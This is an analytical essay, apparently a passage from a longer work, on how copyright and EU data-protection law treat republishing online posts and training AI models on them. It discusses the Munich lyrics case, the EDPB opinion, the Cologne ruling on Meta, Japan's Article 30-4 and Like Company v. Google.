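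Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. The appeal is limited, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* points out. The court can't decide whether training in Britain would have infringed Getty's rights, because Getty abandoned that claim.

The Munich court's finding about outputs matches the moral objection to republication, because people read lyrics that the songwriters had not agreed to republish. Its finding about the weights goes beyond that objection, since its reasoning could make the model a copy even if a perfect filter kept a memorised lyric from ever reaching a reader. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, by contrast, excused the training even while assuming that the models had memorised whole books.

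The status of the weights matters more when a developer releases them. Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B receives nearly all of *Harry Potter* in a form that a short program can turn back into a book. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that people have downloaded the model a million times, and note that a court could see this as a million distributions of the novel. They also see little reason for the law to penalise developers for releasing weights. A model with the same weights kept on a company's own servers may have memorised just as much.

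### The case for separating memorisation from infringement

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, which is mainly about American law, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that courts and researchers have confused memorisation, a technical property of models, with copyright infringement. They think memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.

Memorisation isn't sufficient for copyright infringement because models often memorise things that copyright doesn't protect, such as phone numbers, common phrases and standard licences. Copyright also protects some works more broadly than others. A news report that mostly states facts is protected only against very close copying, while a novel's characters and plot may be protected even against a retelling in new words.

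A model can infringe copyright without reproducing any of its training data. An image model may generate a recognisable Super Mario in a pose that none of its training images contain. A search for matching text or images would miss that picture, even though the character's owner would have an obvious complaint.

Haviv and colleagues also deny that extracting a text from a model proves the model holds a copy of it. An ordinary program can open a PDF for anybody, but researchers extract text from a model by using what they already know, often including part of the text itself. Haviv and colleagues compare the model to an encrypted file whose key nobody has. Such a file contains all the information in a document but arguably isn't a copy of it. They also stress that the user helps make the output. American courts have held that when a customer tells an automated system to record a programme,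 the customer makes the copy, not the company running the system.

They would instead judge each output by whether it is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would have arisen without access to the work.

This is a good account of what a copyright claim about outputs should require, and it suits the no-reader view because it concerns what reaches people. The argument about the model itself depends on how much the user supplies. If a researcher has to type half a book to recover the other half, it makes sense to compare the model to a locked file. The comparison fails for *Harry Potter*, where a few words were enough and nearly all of the novel must have come from the weights, and for the German songs, where the title was enough. It is also not very convincing to blame a user who asks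 an ordinary question and receives an infringing answer.

Utsunomiya and colleagues take almost the opposite position. They argue that unlawful copying is complete when a developer downloads and trains on a work, so no later filter or deletion can undo it. Weights are stable files, and American law recognises a copy even if people need a machine to perceive it. A filter that hides a passage from chatbot users therefore doesn't remove it from the model.

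They are right that a filter can't change what happened earlier, but their argument assumes that the training was unlawful, which is what a fair use analysis is supposed to determine. If training is wrong only when it leads to republication, a reliable filter prevents the wrong rather than just hiding the evidence. But a filter doesn't help if training is wrong because the developer ignored the terms on which people posted their writing.

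### Datasets that are themselves reposts

Sometimes the training data is itself published, so no one has to extract it from a model. In November 2024 a librarian at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, published a million public posts from the social network Bluesky for use in machine-learning research. He had gathered them through a feed that Bluesky leaves open to anyone. The files included the text of the posts and identifiers that could be used to trace the people who wrote them.

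Many Bluesky users were furious, and he withdrew the dataset almost at once, though no court or regulator had ordered him to. He apologised for violating principles of transparency and consent. Other people, some of them apparently annoyed by the complaints, soon uploaded larger collections of Bluesky posts.

A similar dispute began in the spring of 2025, when a Hugging Face user uploaded about 12.6 million works from Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction site. The upload contained works that anyone could read without an account. The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs the archive, sent a copyright takedown notice, and Hugging Face disabled access to the files. The uploader contested the notice and reportedly offered the collection on other sites.

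The stated purpose of both collections was to supply data for machine learning, but they republished people's writing, and anybody could download the files and read the stories or posts. A copyright notice suited the fan-fiction case well because it depended only on whether someone had put other people's writing online without permission, whether to supply training data or to start a rival archive.

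The removals had different grounds and protected different things. The fan-fiction notice relied on ownership of the text. That claim would have helped few Bluesky users, since many posts are too short for copyright protection and an author who objects to being traced isn't mainly worried about the wording. The librarian's apology came closer to addressing the users' complaint, but it depended on his willingness to listen.

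Neither removal could affect the copies that people had already downloaded, and deleting the public files would not change the weights of any model trained on those copies. The uploads may even have increased the number of copies that future developers collect, because a developer who combined the fan-fiction dataset with an ordinary web crawl could get the same story twice.

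## How data-protection law judges publishing and training

The Bluesky users who objected to being traced would have a stronger case under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, than under copyright. Of the laws considered so far, the GDPR also seems the most likely to cover a breach of the terms on which people posted. Suppose Ruth Hallam, the other gardening site and the developer are all in Ireland, so the GDPR clearly covers both copies of her post.

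### A parish website in Sweden

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who taught catechism in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. She described herself and 18 colleagues, sometimes jokingly, and gave names, hobbies and telephone numbers. She wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist hadn't asked her colleagues first, and took the pages down when she learned that some of them minded. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor.

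In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU Court of Justice held that naming people on a web page is processing of personal data, because publishing the page involves loading it onto a server and making it available. The page also mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot, which the Court counted as health data. The GDPR has since replaced the directive that the Court applied, but it kept the relevant definitions.

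The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, such as keeping a private address book. Lindqvist couldn't use the equivalent exemption because an indefinite number of people could read her pages. Her good intentions and volunteer status made no difference. The owner of the other gardening site couldn't use the exemption either, for the same reason, even if the site were only a hobby.

This test depends on the size of the audience, so it suits the complaint that a repost shows Ruth's words to strangers. It is less suited to a case where a member of her arthritis support group sends her secret to her manager. A message to one person looks more like private correspondence than a website does, so the GDPR might not apply to the sender at all, though a court could find that writing to somebody's employer isn't a purely personal activity.

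The reposting site needs a legal basis, most likely legitimate interest. Its owner would have to explain why advice about raised beds required Ruth's name and diagnosis, when a link or an anonymous summary would probably have done. Ruth could ask the site to erase the post. If it had to comply, it would also have to take reasonable steps to tell other sites using the data about her request. This helps address one of Ruth's original objections, that her words stay up after she has changed her mind.

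### The journalism exemption

Publishing can also count in a copier's favour. The GDPR requires EU countries to exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression from some of its rules where necessary for free expression. In *Satamedia* (2008), two Finnish companies had published tax details of about 1.2 million people, first in print and then by text message. The Court of Justice said that an activity can be journalistic if its object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium and even for profit. The Finnish courts nevertheless decided that publishing the records on that scale was excessive, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted their decision in 2017.

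The exemption can also cover people who aren't professional journalists. In *Buivids* (2019), a man filmed officers inside a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. The Court said he might qualify, but that not everything people post online is journalism. A reporter who quoted Ruth in an article about disabled gardeners would have a fairly good claim to the exemption. A site that copied her piece to fill a page would have a weak claim, and a colleague who exposed her illness out of spite would have a weaker one.

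The exemption may excuse the reporter for telling the public about Ruth's arthritis, but it doesn't excuse the developer, because training doesn't inform the public. This reverses the idea that copying is harmless when nobody reads the copy. The distinction is reasonable if the public can benefit from reading about her, but that doesn't mean Ruth would mind the article less than the training.

### Sites that publish other people's posts

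Lindqvist ran her own website, but most people post on sites run by others. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person used publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace, to advertise a woman as offering sexual services, and included her photographs and telephone number. The woman said this was untrue, and Russmedia, the site's owner, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

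The Court of Justice ruled on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was itself a controller of the woman's data, because the advertisement reached the public only through its marketplace. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), such a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and then check that the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements and publishing them unlawfully.

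Russmedia couldn't rely on the EU rules that protect hosts from liability for what users post. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU rules on online marketplaces liability for user content under the GDPR* (2025) describes this as a departure from long-standing case law. Which other sites the ruling covers is less clear. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) links the ruling to marketplaces that process the data in users' posts for their own commercial purposes, and Woods (2025) notes that some commentators question how far it extends. A volunteer-run gardening forum, for example, may not be covered.

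Russmedia did not want to harm the woman and acted quickly once she complained, but neither fact excused it. The duty to hinder copying is aimed at republication, though it may also help keep people's data out of AI training. A site usually can't tell whether a program is downloading a page to republish it elsewhere or to train AI on it, so it would have to obstruct both.

### Purpose limitation and the scraper

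Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller has to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. The people concerned can also consent to the new use, and the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible if there are suitable safeguards. Suppose Ruth's forum, which collected her post in order to publish it, now wants to sell its archive to a developer:

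| Factor | Ruth's forum |
| --- | --- |
| Link between the old and new purposes | Weak, because the forum published advice for gardeners and the developer wants samples of language |
| Context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller | Ruth joined to talk to other gardeners, and the forum never mentioned a sale |
| Nature of the data | Partly health data |
| Possible consequences for the person | She can no longer withdraw the post, and a chatbot might connect her name with her illness |
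| Safeguards | The forum could remove names before the sale |

The second factor resembles the theory of contextual integrity, and together they make the sale look incompatible unless the safeguards are very good. But this test mainly binds the forum. A scraper's operator is a separate controller that collects the post independently. On a common reading, its purpose has been training from the start, so there is no earlier purpose to compare. On a stricter reading, the forum's original purpose would still apply to Ruth's data wherever it went. Europe's regulators have not settled the point. In their 2024 opinion on AI models, they noted that compatibility may be relevant but left the question to national authorities.

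On the common reading of data-protection law, a forum that sells Ruth's post has to justify the change of purpose, but a stranger who takes it without asking does not. Ruth would probably think the stranger had strayed at least as far as the forum from the terms on which she posted. Any complaint about context against the stranger then has to rely on the legitimate-interest test.

### The three steps of legitimate interest

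In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which Europe's national regulators sit together, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board answered in December with EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepted that a developer may train on personal data without consent if it passes three steps:

1. The developer has an interest that is lawful, real and "clearly and precisely articulated".
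2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive way would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't override the developer's interest.

Building a chatbot to assist users can satisfy the first step. The Board tells regulators to expect some detail about the kind of model, its likely functions and whether the developer plans to sell it, even if nobody yet knows every use. The second step can rule out the use of any personal data if a model trained without it would do the same job.

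The third step considers what people could reasonably expect when the developer collected their data. The relevant circumstances include whether the data was public, where it came from, what kind of service it was, what privacy settings people had, whether they had any connection with the developer, and whether they know their data is online. Ruth has no connection with the developer, and she posted on a site for gardeners, but her post was public.

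According to the Board, a developer does not show that people expect training merely by meeting its legal duty to inform them or by mentioning training in its privacy policy. Anyone who operates a scraper must still generally inform people. The GDPR makes an exception where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, but the Board wants regulators to interpret this exception narrowly.

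If the balance goes against a developer, it can add safeguards, such as respecting robots.txt files, leaving time between collecting posts and training on them, letting anyone opt out without giving a reason, or replacing names in the training data with false ones. Under data-protection law, that last measure would benefit Ruth by protecting her privacy, but removing her byline would also deprive her of credit as a writer.

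The Board gives expectations "a key role" but no fixed weight, so two regulators could agree that Ruth never expected training and still disagree about whether the developer may go ahead.

### Personal data inside a model

The Board also considered whether a finished model holds personal data. Some obviously do, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. Other models may retain information about people "absorbed" in their weights. The Board considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that somebody using any reasonably likely means could extract such information or obtain it by asking ordinary questions.

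This resembles the Munich court's approach to song lyrics in that both depend on what people can get out of the weights, but here the wording doesn't matter. A model would hold Ruth's data if people could learn about her arthritis from its output, even in paraphrase. Even an inaccurate inference about her could count. But models rarely memorise text that appears only once, so many will hold nothing about her.

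That could help a developer that broke the rules. The Board imagines a company that trains a model on personal data unlawfully and then makes sure the model is anonymous. If the model's later operation involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and the earlier breach doesn't make it unlawful. Regulators can still act against the training itself. The Board is stricter if the model retains personal data, and says a company that takes over such a model should investigate whether it was developed lawfully.

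The rule makes sense if the danger is that a chatbot will reveal something about Ruth. But if she objects to a company using her post for something she never agreed to, her objection still applies when the model is anonymous, because the company used her post to make it.

### Meta's posts in Cologne

In May 2025, a German court applied these steps to Meta's plan to train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. Training was due to start on 27 May, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer group, asked for an urgent ban. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne (OLG Köln) refused on 23 May. Because the case was urgent, the judges assessed the law only provisionally and needed to find the facts only more likely than not.

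The consumer group argued that Meta had not shown that it needed the posts, because it could use anonymised or artificial data, or train only on people's conversations with its AI. The group also argued that Meta should have to justify every item, that its safeguards wouldn't work in practice, and that the dataset would unlawfully include sensitive data. The judges rejected a further claim, that Meta was illegally combining data from its two platforms, because they thought the relevant law covered only the deliberate linking of one person's data.

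Meta said it wanted to build an assistant that knew regional customs and could answer questions, help plan a holiday or draft a text. The judges found this aim specific enough. They also accepted that Meta needed the posts, because they saw no reliable alternative that would work equally well. They agreed that requiring a justification for each item would make training impossible.

When they weighed the interests, the judges stressed that anyone could already read the posts and find them with a search engine, so training was unlikely to expose people to new social or professional trouble. This is the no-reader argument applied to data protection. The judges counted some risks against Meta, including that a model might retain personal details and that these would be hard to delete later. They thought Meta's safeguards, such as removing some identifying details, reduced these risks.

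The consumer group did fairly well on the question of users' expectations. The judges found that users had to expect training only on posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, when Meta had first planned to start. They wrote that for a long time most people hadn't known that AI systems needed training on large amounts of data. They also found that Meta couldn't rely on the industry's habit of scraping, because companies can't create legitimate expectations by repeating a practice that may be unlawful. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner told the court that improving a service people already use was fundamentally different from building a separate model available to everyone.

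Yet the finding did not change the result. For older posts, the judges relied largely on users' ability to opt out. Meta had told users by email and in its apps, the form was simple, and they had about six weeks. They could also make their posts private instead. The judges gave extra weight to Meta's interest in training because the EU's AI Act is meant to promote European leadership in trustworthy AI.

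This reasoning uses the opt-out to make up for the missing expectation, but that works only for people who notice the message and act on it. Somebody who posted family news in 2012 and ignored an email in 2025 has not clearly agreed to anything. The judges also conceded that an opt-out covers only a user's own account. People couldn't use it to object to what a friend had written about them, and schools and clubs couldn't object on behalf of the people on their pages. The judges still allowed the use of such posts because they considered the intrusion fairly slight.

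The urgent ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025). In August 2025 another German appeal court, in Schleswig, rejected a Dutch foundation's urgent application against Meta because the foundation had waited too long, so the court did not decide the main legal questions.

Ruth would get less protection from an opt-out than Meta's users did, because a scraper's operator has no account for her and may not have her email address. The Cologne judges said that scraping would intrude much more seriously on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards wouldn't apply to it. Their ruling is therefore poor support for a developer who scrapes her forum.

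### Sensitive data that nobody was looking for

The GDPR bans the processing of especially sensitive data, including data about health, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice explained that the exception depends on whether the person intended, explicitly and by a clear action, to make the data accessible to the general public. According to the EDPB's opinion, public access alone isn't enough to show that intent.

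This test does depend on intention, but on the intention of the person who posted. Ruth wrote about her arthritis under her own name on a forum that anyone could read. The Cologne judges would probably say that she met the test, because they thought average users must know that search engines can find their public posts. Her posts to a closed support group would not meet it. The distinction is sensible, and it matters to her.

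But the test concerns only whether she intended to let people see the information, not whether she wanted it used in a particular way. If the exception applies, it lifts the ban for the reposting site, the spiteful colleague and the developer, though each still needs an ordinary legal basis. The Court of Justice set one limit in *Schrems v. Meta* (2024). The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation in a public panel discussion, and the Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from outside its platform, for advertising.

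The exception covers only data that people have made public about themselves, so if a forum member mentioned that Ruth's brother had Parkinson's disease, it wouldn't cover him. A large dataset will inevitably contain such sentences. The Court of Justice has said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Applied literally, that would forbid most training on web pages.

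Meta wasn't trying to find out about anyone's illnesses. German legal scholars had often argued that the ban on processing sensitive data shouldn't apply to companies without such an aim, but the Cologne judges acknowledged that the Court of Justice had rejected that argument. They relied instead on a 2019 ruling that a search company has to apply the ban only after somebody asks it to remove a result. The judges reasoned that when a developer takes in sensitive data without seeking it, the ban likewise needs "activation" by a request from the person concerned. They added that European legislators knew about mass training when they passed the AI Act and would have said so if they had thought it unlawful.

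This comes close to restoring the excuse that the higher court refused, because a developer again benefits from having no particular aim. It also works badly for Ruth's brother, who would have to find out that his illness was in a training file before he could activate the protection. He can search for his own name and ask a search engine to remove a result, but he can't search a company's private dataset. *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, a legal opinion from the German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, objects that the Cologne reasoning reverses the logic of protection and leaves individuals without any.

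The judges weren't certain either. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, they indicated they would refer the question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has proposed legislation to settle some of this. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the November 2025 package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs by amending several digital laws, including the GDPR. A new article would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. If some sensitive data remained in a dataset after a developer had tried to avoid collecting it, and removing it would take disproportionate effort, the developer could keep it but would have to prevent it from appearing in outputs.

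The EU's member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. It keeps the article on AI, now numbered 88bis, and the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Germany had wanted its effects assessed first.

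None of this is law yet. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and its political groups still disagreed widely in early October. Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate a final text with the Commission. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July.

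People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the article would mainly give a disputed practice a clear legal basis. The privacy group noyb predicts in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Its founder, Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation", and the group warns that it would affect decades-old data and people who were never customers of an AI company.

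The critics' word "automatically" may be an overstatement, since the article still refers to legitimate interest, which has always required balancing. Their objection about safeguards is stronger. The Commission's draft gave people an unconditional right to object. According to noyb, the Council's text refers to the existing right, which requires people to give reasons based on their own situation, and adds no real protection. In the Cologne case, the opt-out did much to justify using posts by people who had not expected training. A company that could rely on the new article without offering an opt-out would have a much weaker justification for using such posts.

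### Limiting what a trained model may do

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier think the law regulates the wrong object. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), they propose applying purpose limitation to models as well as to data. Anyone who trains a model would have to specify its purpose beforehand, and nobody would then be allowed to use it for another.

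They worry about what happens after anonymisation. Suppose the university laboratory that copied Ruth's forum to study pain trains a model to recognise arthritis from the way people write. The model retains nothing about Ruth or any other member, so the GDPR may not cover it. An insurance company could then buy it and use it to estimate the health of applicants who have never visited the forum. Ruth shared her story to help people with arthritis, and the insurer would use it to charge them more. The proposal would prohibit using a model trained for medical research to price insurance.

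This answers a complaint that none of the current tests addresses, since it protects what people's data helped to build and also protects people who supplied no data. It is harder to apply to a chatbot. A developer would say that the model's purpose was to answer questions or assist with writing, which excludes almost nothing. If regulators required a narrower purpose, they would rule out many useful applications that no one had thought of during training. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it has little control over how others use them.

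The proposal also covers later uses, not how a developer obtained the posts. A company could scrape Ruth's forum against its members' wishes, state an admirable purpose and keep to it. The insurer's applicants would be safe, but Ruth would still have her original complaint.

### Context and precision

Two developers might both scrape Ruth's forum. One says only that it wants the posts "to develop AI". The other describes a chatbot that will give practical advice in everyday English, explains how it will work and says that it will charge a subscription. The second developer is much more likely to pass the first step of the legitimate interest test, but Ruth would have as much reason to object to it as to the first, since both used her post outside the forum without asking her.

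Stating a purpose precisely does have some value. The EDPB argues that regulators must know what a company is trying to do before they can properly weigh the benefits and risks, and the same is true of judging what people expected. A vague statement could let a company present a gardening assistant while concealing an insurance tool. But precision only makes it possible to examine a breach of context, and a clear description does not make people welcome a use they object to.

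Some GDPR tests depend on context. The compatibility factors include the relationship in which somebody shared data, and the balancing test takes into account what people could reasonably expect. These considerations are close to the reasons people give for objecting to training, and closer than anything in American fair use. But scrapers may avoid the compatibility factors because they are new controllers, and the Cologne judges found a breach of expectations but did not treat it as decisive.

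The judges could have given it more weight, for example by letting Meta train on posts written after 26 June 2024 and requiring the company to ask before using older ones. Meta would then have lost most of its archive, since relatively few people answer such requests, and the judges thought this loss would harm the core of the company's interest.

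## Laws that write the permitted purpose into the rule

The Cologne judges had to weigh Meta's interests against its users' because the GDPR leaves that weighing to regulators and courts. American judges do similar weighing under the four fair use factors. Legislatures in Japan, the European Union, Singapore and the United Kingdom have tried to settle more of the question in advance by naming the purposes for which people may copy without permission, though they chose rather different purposes.

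A model that imitates one person is a hard case for all of these laws. Suppose Colin Treharne, a bus driver, has posted forty ghost stories about canal boats on a free fiction site. A company takes an existing language model, trains it a little further on those stories alone, and sells subscribers new ghost stories in Colin's manner. The subscribers may never see a sentence he wrote. But the company wants Colin's writing in particular, unlike the developer that used Ruth Hallam's post as one page among billions.

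### Enjoyment in Japanese law

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, almost directly states the difference between showing a text and processing it. It lets people use a work, as far as necessary, if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses nor to let others enjoy them. The article gives data analysis as an example. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, explains enjoyment as satisfying an intellectual or emotional need by reading, watching or listening. Someone who reads Ruth's post to find out how high to build a garden bed therefore enjoys it in the legal sense.

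The exception does not cover the site that reposts Ruth's piece or a spiteful colleague who reposts it, because both put her thoughts in front of readers. It normally covers a developer that trains a general model on the piece, whether the developer wants profit or knowledge. The exception is close to a statutory version of the theory of non-expressive use. Stober and Dornis count the law among the most permissive in the world but call its actual scope "far from clear".

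Much of the uncertainty concerns training with two purposes. A developer can process stories to adjust a model's weights and also want the model to reproduce their expression for people to read. In guidance from 2024, the Agency took the view that the exception does not apply if enjoyment is one of the purposes. Its main example is a developer that tunes a model to output some or all of the creative expression in the training works. An occasional close copy in the output doesn't prove that the developer had this purpose, but frequent close copies are evidence of it. A court can therefore infer the purpose from the model's output without relying on what the developer says it intended.

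The guidance also treats a creator's style as an unprotected idea, so a developer may generally tune a model to imitate it. But a small group of works by one person may share expression as well as style, and a developer that tunes a model to reproduce that expression has a purpose of enjoyment.

Colin's case would depend on what his forty stories have in common and how much of it the company wanted. He has a good argument if the same drowned lock-keeper narrates half of them in much the same phrases and then appears in the subscribers' stories, but probably not if the company wanted only his short sentences and slow sense of dread. He may think this distinction ignores what matters, since the dread took him years to develop and is what the subscribers are paying for.

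A proviso to Article 30-4 withdraws the exception if a use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The standard example is a developer copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The Agency thought the proviso might also apply if a developer got around technical barriers on a site whose owner was likely to sell such a database in future. It did not extend the proviso to competition from new works that share only a style, although some members of its advisory committee thought that enough of this competition could qualify as unreasonable harm. Colin sells neither stories nor data, so the proviso gives him very little protection.

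### The Japanese newspapers and Perplexity

Newspapers sell their archives, and three of Japan's largest have sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. The Yomiuri Shimbun sued in the Tokyo District Court in August 2025, accusing Perplexity of taking about 120,000 articles between February and June that year, and asked for roughly 2.2 billion yen. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun filed a joint suit later that month, asking for 2.2 billion yen each. They said Perplexity had ignored their robots.txt files and attributed false information to them.

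The suits are a borderline test of Article 30-4 because they concern retrieval, not training. Perplexity fetches articles to answer questions about them. According to the Agency's guidance, a company has a purpose of enjoyment if it builds a retrieval database so that its answers can include creative expression from the stored works. Perplexity's best argument under Article 30-4 is that it stores the text only to extract facts, which it then reports in new words. Article 47-5 separately allows minor excerpts alongside search results, but an answer that reproduces a good part of an article would go beyond that.

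The Yomiuri also complained that people who read Perplexity's answers don't visit its site, which costs it advertising income. This is the replacement view, which matters under Article 30-4 mainly through the proviso. If the newspapers win because the answers repeated their wording, we will learn little about whether a developer may train on Ruth's post or Colin's stories.

### Data mining in the European Union

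The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique "aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, quotes this definition in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026).

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research. They can keep their copies indefinitely, for instance to check results, and authors can't refuse. Article 4 lets anyone mine for any reason, including profit, but they can keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and authors can opt out. Both articles require lawful access to the work. Article 3 therefore requires two purposes, mining and research, while Article 4 requires only mining.

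The legal scholar Guido Westkamp thinks the debate about AI training has become too concerned with how long copies last. In an abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog's *Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models* (2026), he argues that how long a copy lasts reveals little about the interests at stake, which he identifies as economic substitution and personality. Ruth would probably agree, because a developer that deletes her post the day after training has complied with the rule on keeping copies but has still used her post in a way she never agreed to.

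Lawyers also disagree about whether training a generative model counts as mining. Stober and Dornis argue that it doesn't, because mining aims to discover something, such as the chords in a recording, while generative training aims to produce more material like the data. On their view, neither article would cover training a chatbot. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat blog, argues that the definition does cover copying lawfully accessible data to develop an algorithm that estimates probabilities. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, agrees that Article 4 would authorise training where nobody has validly opted out, and doubts that training itself reproduces works.

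The wording seems to favour the broader reading, since the definition covers generating information and doesn't restrict what people may do with it afterwards. The EU's AI Act gives this reading some support. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) notes that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under the directive, which would be odd if Article 4 never covered training. This isn't conclusive, because Stober and Dornis regard the Act as mainly a product safety law. Politicians haven't settled the matter either. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen insists the exception covers AI training, while the European Parliament is considering whether to make developers buy licences.

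### Kneschke v. LAION

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for AI research. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website in 2021 and used software to check whether the picture matched its description. It then added the description and the picture's web address to a dataset of nearly six billion entries, which contained links to pictures but not the pictures themselves.

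The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. According to the law firm Revera, the court relied on the exception for scientific research and did not decide whether Article 4 applied. The city's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and found that LAION could rely on both exceptions. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

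The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbade automated downloading. The appeal judges held that this was not a valid opt-out, because an opt-out had to be machine-readable and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could reliably interpret such terms. If training is wrong when it breaks the terms of sharing, the court excused a fairly clear breach, since any person could understand the prohibition.

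The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. LAION compared a photograph with its caption, which almost anyone would call analysis, and did not train a generative model on the photograph. Stober and Dornis could accept the outcome without accepting that a company may train an image generator on Kneschke's work.

### Like Company v. Google

*Like Company v. Google* is the EU Court of Justice's first case about generative AI. Like Company publishes a free, ad-funded Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the site reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Someone later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. Gemini's response described a special 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the dolphins, neither of which was in the article.

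Like Company relies on a right that the directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two about training and two about chatbot answers. The European Copyright Society urged the judges to be cautious, partly because the facts were "murky". The Court heard the case in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, and Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November. The judges are still deliberating and don't have to follow his opinion.

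Szpunar advised the CJEU not to answer the questions about training. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an online use of a press publication. Szpunar nevertheless said that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, though he warned that he would sometimes give "a provisional view only" on hypothetical matters.

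Szpunar set two limits, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protections. Stober and Dornis, by contrast, read the directive as covering pirated files that anyone can download freely. Developers must also respect opt-outs, including those in robots.txt. Szpunar thought even a sentence in a site's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. An opt-out that failed in Hamburg because of the software of 2021 might therefore succeed now, although the author's wishes are no clearer.

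Szpunar proposed a different test for answers that draw on live articles. A chatbot's provider may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression so much that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Everyone remains free to repeat the facts.

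The second part of the test combines the no-reader view and the replacement view only where they overlap. A chatbot that retells the dolphin story accurately in fresh words might take every visitor from the site without infringing anything. According to Rijo's account of the opinion, Gemini's summary probably doesn't infringe either. Its invented details make it a poor summary, and the site's publisher might object to them more than to a faithful copy, but this right protects the article's expression, not the site's reputation for accuracy.

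Colin would do no better under Article 4 if Szpunar is right. The definition of mining applies equally to billions of pages and to forty stories by one man, so the main question would be whether he or the fiction site had validly opted out before the company copied the stories. A court would also have to apply the three-step test, under which an exception may cover only special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Szpunar did not think this test ruled out training in general. A judge might see a product built to imitate one living author differently, but Colin gives his stories away, so it would be hard to show what exploitation the company had interfered with. If a university tuned the same model to study literary imitation, Article 3 would let it ignore a valid opt-out.

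### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, which expressly includes using a work as an example of a type of data to improve how a computer program handles that type. The Act gives the example of training a program to recognise images. Commercial developers can rely on the exception, authors can't opt out of it, and contracts can't override it.

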